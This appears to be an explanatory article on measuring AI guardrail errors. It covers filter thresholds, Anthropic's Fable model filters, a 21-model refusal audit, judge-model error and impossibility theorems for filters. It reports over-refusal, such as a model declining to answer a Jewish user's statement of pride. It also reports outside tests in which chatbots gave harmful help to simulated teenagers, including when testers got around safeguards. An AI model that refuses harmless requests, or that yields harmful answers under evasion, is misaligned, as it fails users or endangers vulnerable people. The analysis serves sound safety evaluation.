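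In the company's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. Fable 5 could now help people with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

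A developer can block fewer harmless messages by raising the threshold for blocking, but this also lets more harmful messages through. Improving the filter can avoid that tradeoff. Anthropic describes a filter that had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to allow more requests. Anthropic doesn't report the effects of these two changes separately.

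The 85 percent figure is also ambiguous because Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August, the company said it was the fall in biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, describes it as the fall in how often the filter flagged harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Under either description, a medical student would notice a large improvement, but a virologist might notice none.

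### The September cybersecurity change

Anthropic adjusted its cybersecurity filter differently, partly by changing the rules. In July, it had published the four categories that the filter was supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised tests that imitate a break-in, writing code to exploit a flaw | Block until the company has better ways to identify legitimate users |
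| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying for a security certificate | Allow |

When Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 in September, Anthropic began letting everyone use the model to find flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The company kept blocking searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form a computer runs, because attackers are more likely to work without the source code. It also kept blocking requests for break-in tests and for code that exploits flaws, which went to an Opus model instead.

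Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. It also described the change as 60 percent fewer false positives. The two figures would be close if nearly all the earlier blocks were mistakes, as in the base-rate example. But part of the drop in blocks came because Anthropic allowed a task it had previously restricted, which doesn't make the filter more accurate.

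The new filter still blocked defensive coding more often than the one on Opus 5. Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable at cyberattacks. This follows the rule that the blocking threshold should be lower when a miss does more harm, as it does with a more capable model. A company that keeps releasing stronger models may have to keep improving its filters just to hold over-refusal steady.

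A block also harms some tasks more than others. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the filters on. In a test of completing tasks on a computer, a filter's intervention meant a score of zero. In most of the other tests, an Opus model took over and could still finish the job. A chatbot user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses little, but a business may lose hours of automated work if a filter stops it near the end.

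A product's instructions can shift the balance too. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 without its filters, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the instructions from the Claude.ai website. The website's instructions lowered the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 5.3 to 0.5 percent and raised the refusal rate for sensitive but harmless requests from zero to 0.34 percent. A business that uses the API and writes no safety instructions therefore gets a more permissive chatbot than a visitor to the website does.

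### What a fall in blocks can hide

A company that reports only how many blocks it has removed leaves out how many harmful requests its guardrail now misses. The base-rate example shows that readers can infer little about those misses from the total number of blocks. At the medium threshold, the guardrail blocked about 509 messages per million, and an 85 percent cut would leave about 76. The table gives two hypothetical ways to reach that total.

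| | Total blocks | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 509 | 500 | 9 | 1 |
| After improving the filter | 76 | 67 | 9 | 1 |
| After only raising the threshold | 76 | 75 | 1 | 9 |

Users would be equally pleased with either change, and a journalist counting fallbacks would find the same 85 percent drop, but one filter misses nine times as many harmful requests as the other. Harmful messages are such a small part of the total that almost all of them could start getting through without noticeably changing the number of blocks.

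Anthropic's August announcement gives no miss rate for biology. It reports that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which could be true of a filter that misses one such request in 1,000 or one in ten. The filter may be good, but the 85 percent figure isn't evidence of that. Anthropic might worry that publishing a miss rate would help attackers, but a single overall rate would tell them little about which requests get through.

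Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. The September system card reports the share of harmful examples that the filter flagged, and Fable 5.1's filter got the maximum score on the company's own test set. It also reports fewer blocks on defensive coding, so readers have evidence about both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. The filter may still miss harmful requests outside the test set, but its score makes it less likely that Anthropic reduced blocking simply by letting harmful requests through.

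### The argument over starting broad

Anthropic's main argument for blocking so much in June is that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone, by an estimated weeks or months. Launching without one let people such as programmers and accountants use the model that much sooner. Biologists who fell back to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the launch, apart from the interruptions. Loosening a strict filter later is also safer than tightening a loose one, since nobody can take back a harmful answer.

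The critics' case is strongest where blocking prevented little harm. If other public models can find the same software flaw, an attacker can use one of them, while a defender who relies on Fable 5 loses some help. Anthropic partly accepted this point in its July rules, which are meant to block the search for flaws only when the model can find ones that other widely available models can't. Many of the biology blocks were also easy to recognise as mistakes. A question about a blood test has little to do with weapons research, and Anthropic could have written a rule to allow it before the launch, although every exception needs testing and the filter had to catch disguised requests.

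The broad start looks reasonable for advanced biology, where one missed request could be catastrophic and users could see the fallback. It is harder to defend for elementary medical questions, which the filter kept blocking for almost two months, counting the suspension. The hidden restriction had the weakest justification, and Anthropic withdrew it almost at once. But this judgement depends on the company continuing to narrow the filters after the launch, when the pressure to do so may fade. Some of that pressure comes from users' complaints, while the people a missed request would harm have no similar way to object beforehand.

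### Access for verified professionals

Filters can be more permissive for people whose identity and work the company has checked. If verified biologists are 100 times less likely than the public to have a harmful purpose, a message that has a 0.1 percent chance of harm when a stranger sends it has about a 0.001 percent chance when a verified biologist does. With a cutoff of 0.01 percent, the system would block the stranger and answer the biologist. A wrong block may also do more harm when it delays someone's research, which justifies a higher cutoff.

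Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with filters suited to research and development. The Cyber Verification Program does something similar for defensive security work. Each relaxes the filters only in its own field, so a verified biologist still can't use the model for a cyberattack.

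These programmes have been slow to reach the people they are for. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks, but it did not report enrolling its first participants until 27 August. That day it also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, though those working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models. A biology professor could therefore prove her position to get the discount and still be unable to use Fable 5 for her own subject. In early September, the cybersecurity programme covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so a virologist in Nairobi could not use it, whatever her credentials.

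Wider enrolment would leave out other people with good reasons to ask, such as students, independent security researchers and carers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Someone's profession also reveals little about their intentions, and the people in Anthropic's September misuse cases were working scientists. A company that verifies its users therefore still has to monitor how they use the model, and some laboratories will be reluctant to give an outside company records of unpublished research.

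## Testing whether the guardrail works

Once a company has set its thresholds, it has to find out how often the finished guardrail makes each kind of mistake. Testers send the chatbot harmless and harmful requests, then count how many harmless ones it refused and how many harmful ones it complied with. But both counts change with the choice of requests, and people and programs disagree about which answers are harmful.

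### Two error rates for 21 models

Many safety tests measure only over-refusal or only harmful compliance, so a model can look good on one test by doing badly on the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models, using four public sets of prompts.

| Test set | What it contains | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 80,359 | 655 |
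| ToxiGen | Hateful and harmless text about 13 groups of people | 125,279 | 125,672 |
| XSTest | Safe and unsafe requests with similar wording | 250 | 200 |
| BOLD | Prompts about people and beliefs, taken from Wikipedia | 7,201 | 0 |

The testing produced more than 7.1 million prompt-answer pairs across the 21 models. Each answer counted as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, so a good safe answer was a success.

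The results for five of the models on OR-Bench show how little one rate reveals about the other.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A model that refuses many harmless prompts can still comply with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of harmless prompts but complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors.

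Al Hasan and Biswas calculated the correlation between models' refusal and compliance rates. The coefficient, r, would be close to −1 if models that refused more always complied less, but it was −0.032, which is almost no correlation. They concluded that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful prompts.

That conclusion depends a good deal on Airavata. Among the other 20 models, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about −0.4. That would be a moderate tradeoff, but 20 models are too few to be sure of it. Even a correlation of that size is far too weak for a developer to estimate one error rate from the other.

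This is consistent with the tradeoff in setting one filter's threshold, because two models can differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The rates also vary between test sets, so a company that advertises a low rate of compliance with harmful prompts may have picked an easy test. Airavata refused 50 percent of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen but less than 2 percent of those in XSTest. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.7 percent of harmful prompts in OR-Bench, 12.4 percent in XSTest and 0.2 percent in ToxiGen.

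A developer also can't safely reuse an old result for a new version. The three small Llama models, from oldest to newest, refused 6.6, 17.1 and 8.6 percent of ToxiGen's harmless prompts, although Al Hasan and Biswas describe refusal behavior as fairly stable within a family of models. Their tests of that family pattern also fell short of statistical significance. The audit covers only open models, most of them small and some several years old, so its figures don't describe the chatbots most people use in late 2026.

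### Errors that fall on particular groups

An overall refusal rate can hide poor treatment of a small group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 percent of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.5 percent of those about Latinos and 16.3 percent of those about Jewish people. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, the older Llama-3-8B declined to respond because the reply might seem discriminatory. The group's name seems to have triggered the refusal.

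Overall refusal rates can make a model look biased even when it treats groups alike, because a test set may contain a larger share of hateful prompts about one group than another. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of hateful prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60 percent of the prompts about group A are hateful, the model refuses 40 percent of them overall (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10). If 40 percent of the prompts about group B are hateful, it refuses 30 percent (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10).

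Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of prompts:

P(refusal, adjusted) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(refusal | group, t) × P(t)

Here t is the type of prompt, hateful or harmless, and P(t) is that type's share of the whole test set. With an even mix of the two types, groups A and B would both have a refusal rate of 35 percent. In the real data, the correction changed Llama-3-8B's refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points.

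They also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Their table clearly supports this only for Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of hateful prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6 and 5.7 percent of those about every other group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe answers, 0.05 percent, on prompts about mental disability and its highest, 0.59 percent, on prompts about Jewish people. The least protected group differs from model to model, so developers have to test their own model on each group separately.

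### Models as judges

Reading 7.1 million answers at a minute each would take one person nearly 60 years of full-time work. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore used judge models, language models that read a prompt and an answer and assign a label. They used two from different companies, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, because a judge might share the tendencies of models from its own family.

The Llama and Qwen judges agreed closely about over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.99 between their rates for the 21 models, but for harmful compliance the correlation was 0.356. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11 percent according to the Llama judge and 1.12 percent according to the Qwen judge. Most of the disagreements were about answers that gave some help after a warning, or that helped indirectly. Human annotators also disagree about such answers.

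A small error in the judge matters most when harmful answers are rare. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the judge catches a share s of them and wrongly marks a share f of safe answers as harmful, the measured rate m is:

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the true rate gives:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the measured rate of harmful answers is 1.12 percent and the judge catches 90 percent of them. If the judge also wrongly marks 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, the true rate is about 0.13 percent. If it wrongly marks only 0.5 percent, the true rate is about 0.69 percent, roughly five times higher. The same uncertainty about the judge would hardly affect the estimate for DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose measured rate on OR-Bench is 29.7 percent.

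One way to check the judge is to have people label a random sample of the answers it judged, including ones it passed as safe, and estimate s and f from those labels. One of the researchers inspected 50 answers from XSTest and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The paper describes all 50 as cases where the judges disagreed, but these counts mean the researcher agreed with both judges on at least 38, so the judges must have given the same label to those answers. The check is too small and too unclear to settle which judge is more accurate.

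### What a clean result proves

Five models in the audit gave no unsafe answers to OR-Bench's 655 harmful prompts. The results table lists their unsafe-answer rate as 0.00 percent, plus or minus 0.00. The usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), always gives zero when the measured rate p is zero, so the zero margin doesn't mean the rate is certain.

A better method is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each test has a probability p of failing, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

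(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a guardrail that passes 655 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.46 percent, or about one in 218. The rule also applies to GOV.UK Chat, whose guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick it during the pilots.

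| Tests without a failure | True failure rate could still be | Failures in a billion requests like the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | 0.59% | 5.9 million |
| 655 | 0.46% | 4.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a guardrail that fails an average of three times in 10,000 would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in 20, so a clean run can't rule out that failure rate. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.047 percent.

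The last column depends on what the tests represent. If the 10,000 tests were a random sample of all messages, a company handling a billion messages could give up to 300,000 harmful answers. If the tests were all harmful requests, the limit applies only to the harmful requests among the billion. At the illustrative rate of 10 per million, there would be 10,000 harmful requests, and up to three would get a harmful answer. A press release that reported only "no failures in 10,000 tests" could describe either case.

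### Why test prompts are a poor sample

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the requests the company wants to know about, but usually neither assumption is true.

Testers often produce a large set of prompts by rewording a small one. If they write 100 harmful requests and have a program paraphrase each in 100 ways, they have 10,000 prompts but only 100 distinct requests. In the extreme case where rewording never changes the outcome, the 10,000 tests give no more information than 100 would. If the guardrail blocks every prompt, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is then about 3 percent rather than 0.03 percent.

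Researchers write test prompts by guessing what people will ask, so the prompts tend to be short, grammatical and obviously about one thing. A real request may include a photograph, spelling mistakes and an unrelated question. Developers can also train models on public test sets, either deliberately or because the prompts have spread across the web. The model's score then improves without much change in how it responds to real users.

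People who want a harmful answer send requests that are even less like a random sample, because they look for ones on which the guardrail fails. Someone who tries 1,000 different requests, each with a 0.03 percent chance of success, has about a 26 percent chance of at least one success. They can then reuse whatever worked and share it. For those people, the failure rate may be close to 100 percent even though the average is tiny. This is why companies pay for red-teaming as well as running fixed tests.

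A company can get closer to the real rate by sampling its own traffic, where privacy rules allow. A random sample would contain almost no harmful messages, so reviewers can read more of the messages that the filter scored as likely harmful and give each one less weight in the estimate to compensate. This is efficient for harm that the filter partly recognises, but unreliable for harm that it scores as completely safe, because reviewers read very few messages with that score and each harmful one they find changes the estimate a great deal.

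### Long conversations

Most test sets consist of single prompts, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. It said ChatGPT might, for example, correctly suggest a crisis line when somebody first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

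Outside testers later reported the same weakness. Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* describes a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's chatbot by Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and Common Sense Media, a non-profit focused on children and technology. The study concluded that the chatbots could not safely support teenagers with mental-health problems, and that their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations. That is worrying, but a developer can't tell from it whether performance starts to degrade after ten messages or a hundred.

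Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because each answer is another chance to fail. If 0.03 percent of answers to a distressed user were harmful, and the failures were independent, a conversation with 200 answers would have about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Testers who report failures per answer will therefore get a much lower figure than those who report failures per conversation.

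To find out whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation, a developer could send the same 500 harmful requests twice, once as the opening message and once after 100 harmless messages. Any difference between the two failure rates would come from the earlier conversation. Writing the earlier messages and answers in advance takes less computation, because the model then produces only the last answer. But real conversations drift partly because of what the model has said. Letting it write all the earlier answers would be more realistic and would require about 50,000 answers instead of 500. A person or another model would also have to play the user.

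A conversation can also be harmful even if no single answer is. For example, a chatbot might reply kindly to a lonely teenager 300 times without ever suggesting that she talk to anybody else. A judge model that reads one answer at a time would pass all 300 replies.

### Other languages

The 21-model audit used only English prompts, though it included models from Japan, Korea, India and the Middle East. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek may behave differently in their native languages. Airavata's poor results may be a poor guide to how it responds to someone writing in Hindi.

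An average failure rate can hide large differences between languages. If 95 percent of tests are in English with a failure rate of 0.5 percent, and 5 percent are in Swahili with a failure rate of 10 percent, the overall rate is just under 1 percent. That figure doesn't show that the guardrail fails 20 times as often in Swahili as in English.

Some outside evaluations now cover more than one language. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested chatbots in English and French on six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian law, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. The testers used 420 multi-step attacks. The share of harmful responses ranged from under 2 percent for the most resistant system offered to developers to about two-thirds for the most permissive consumer product.

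That very large gap between systems matters to small operators because an app inherits the baseline safety of the model it runs on. It doesn't measure the gap between languages, which would require comparing the same requests to the same system in both. French is also a fairly easy case because developers have plenty of French text for training. Good results in French wouldn't show that a guardrail works in Swahili, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of more harmful behaviour in languages with little training data.

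A developer comparing a guardrail's failure rates across languages needs about 2,300 harmful prompts in each language to have a good chance of telling a rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. For 20 languages, that is 46,000 prompts. The judge model may also be weak in Swahili. It could then pass a harmful answer for the same reason the guardrail did, and the test would miss the failure.

### Outside tests in late 2026

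Tests by outsiders are valuable because a company chooses what to publish about itself. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that investigators got each of four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to provide information that could help someone carry out an attack, although the safeguards did react to the investigators' requests.

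A result like this shows that determined people can get past a guardrail. It doesn't measure how often the guardrail fails, and it can't be used to rank the four companies.

In the same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT with simulated child users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that CCDH classified 41 percent of the responses as harmful, and 82 percent when testers used simple ways to get around the safeguards. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. OpenAI had also promised to notify parents when a child seems to be in crisis, but the group found that ChatGPT failed to do so in almost all cases.

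Newsroom America doesn't give the number of responses or explain how the group chose its prompts. If the testers asked mostly about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 41 percent is the rate for those subjects, not for everything children ask. That rate would still be alarming, because bad answers on those subjects can do the most damage. The group also has a stake in the outcome, since it says its research is helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI that month for allegedly endangering children.

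The design of the group's earlier test is clearer. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that in 2025 researchers created three accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT as those teenagers. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that they classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. OpenAI said at the time that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations. The fall from over half to 41 percent would be evidence of progress only if the group had used the same prompts and definition of harm both times.

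A separate evaluation in October 2026 tested the product's other safeguards in more detail. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger protections and alerts for parents. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed and some got worse with the new mode. It rates the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

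The parental alerts did especially badly. The institute's testers got none when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. In one part of the assessment, 450 prompts led to only two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late, a serious failure that a test would miss if it only counted alerts.

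Like most tests by campaigners, these mainly measure missed harms. A system that alerted parents to every sad message would score perfectly, but teenagers might learn never to mention being sad. To judge the alerts, testers would also need to try a set of ordinary complaints about school, friends and heartbreak, and count how many triggered an alert to parents.

### What mathematics rules out

Better testing can show where a guardrail fails, but two theoretical works conclude, with qualifications, that a perfect filter is impossible.

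*LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov and colleagues, shows that filtering answers by their meaning can be an undecidable problem, so no program could give the correct verdict in every case. It adds that even correct verdicts on single answers would not be enough, because someone can combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one. The paper concludes that developers should treat harmful outputs as a security problem and not expect better classifiers to solve it.

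Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some chatbot models, no filter can tell certain harmful messages from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. The proof assumes that some problems can't be solved without a set amount of computing time, an assumption familiar from cryptography.

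The theorem's speed condition is realistic because companies want filters that cost much less than the chatbot. The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the chatbot, but such a filter would be expensive, and the company would then have to make sure the filter was safe too.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even when the filter has more computing power than the model, though not unlimited power. They show that for any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful answers from the original model's. The result matters mainly where harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in a long business plan with an illegal effect hidden in its details, and has little bearing on an obvious death threat.

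Both theorems prove only that certain models exist, and the researchers designed those models for the proofs. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT or Claude is such a model. Ball and colleagues reply that apparently artificial weaknesses have become real problems before. In 2016, for example, someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

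Ball and colleagues argue more broadly that external safeguards alone can't make a model safe, because its judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. This claim is stronger than most developers need, but it is a good reason not to rely only on external filters, and it supports training the model itself to recognise harm. The theorem doesn't cover Anthropic's probes, because they read the model's internal activations, but that doesn't prove the probes catch everything.

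A limit on the worst case also doesn't determine how well a filter performs on ordinary traffic. No program can correctly identify every computer virus, yet antivirus software stops a great many of them. Similarly, a filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests people actually send is compatible with both sets of theorems. It prevents the same amount of harm whether or not someone could, with enough effort, construct a request it would miss. For requests like that, the company needs measures that don't depend on recognising the text, such as limits on what the chatbot is allowed to do.
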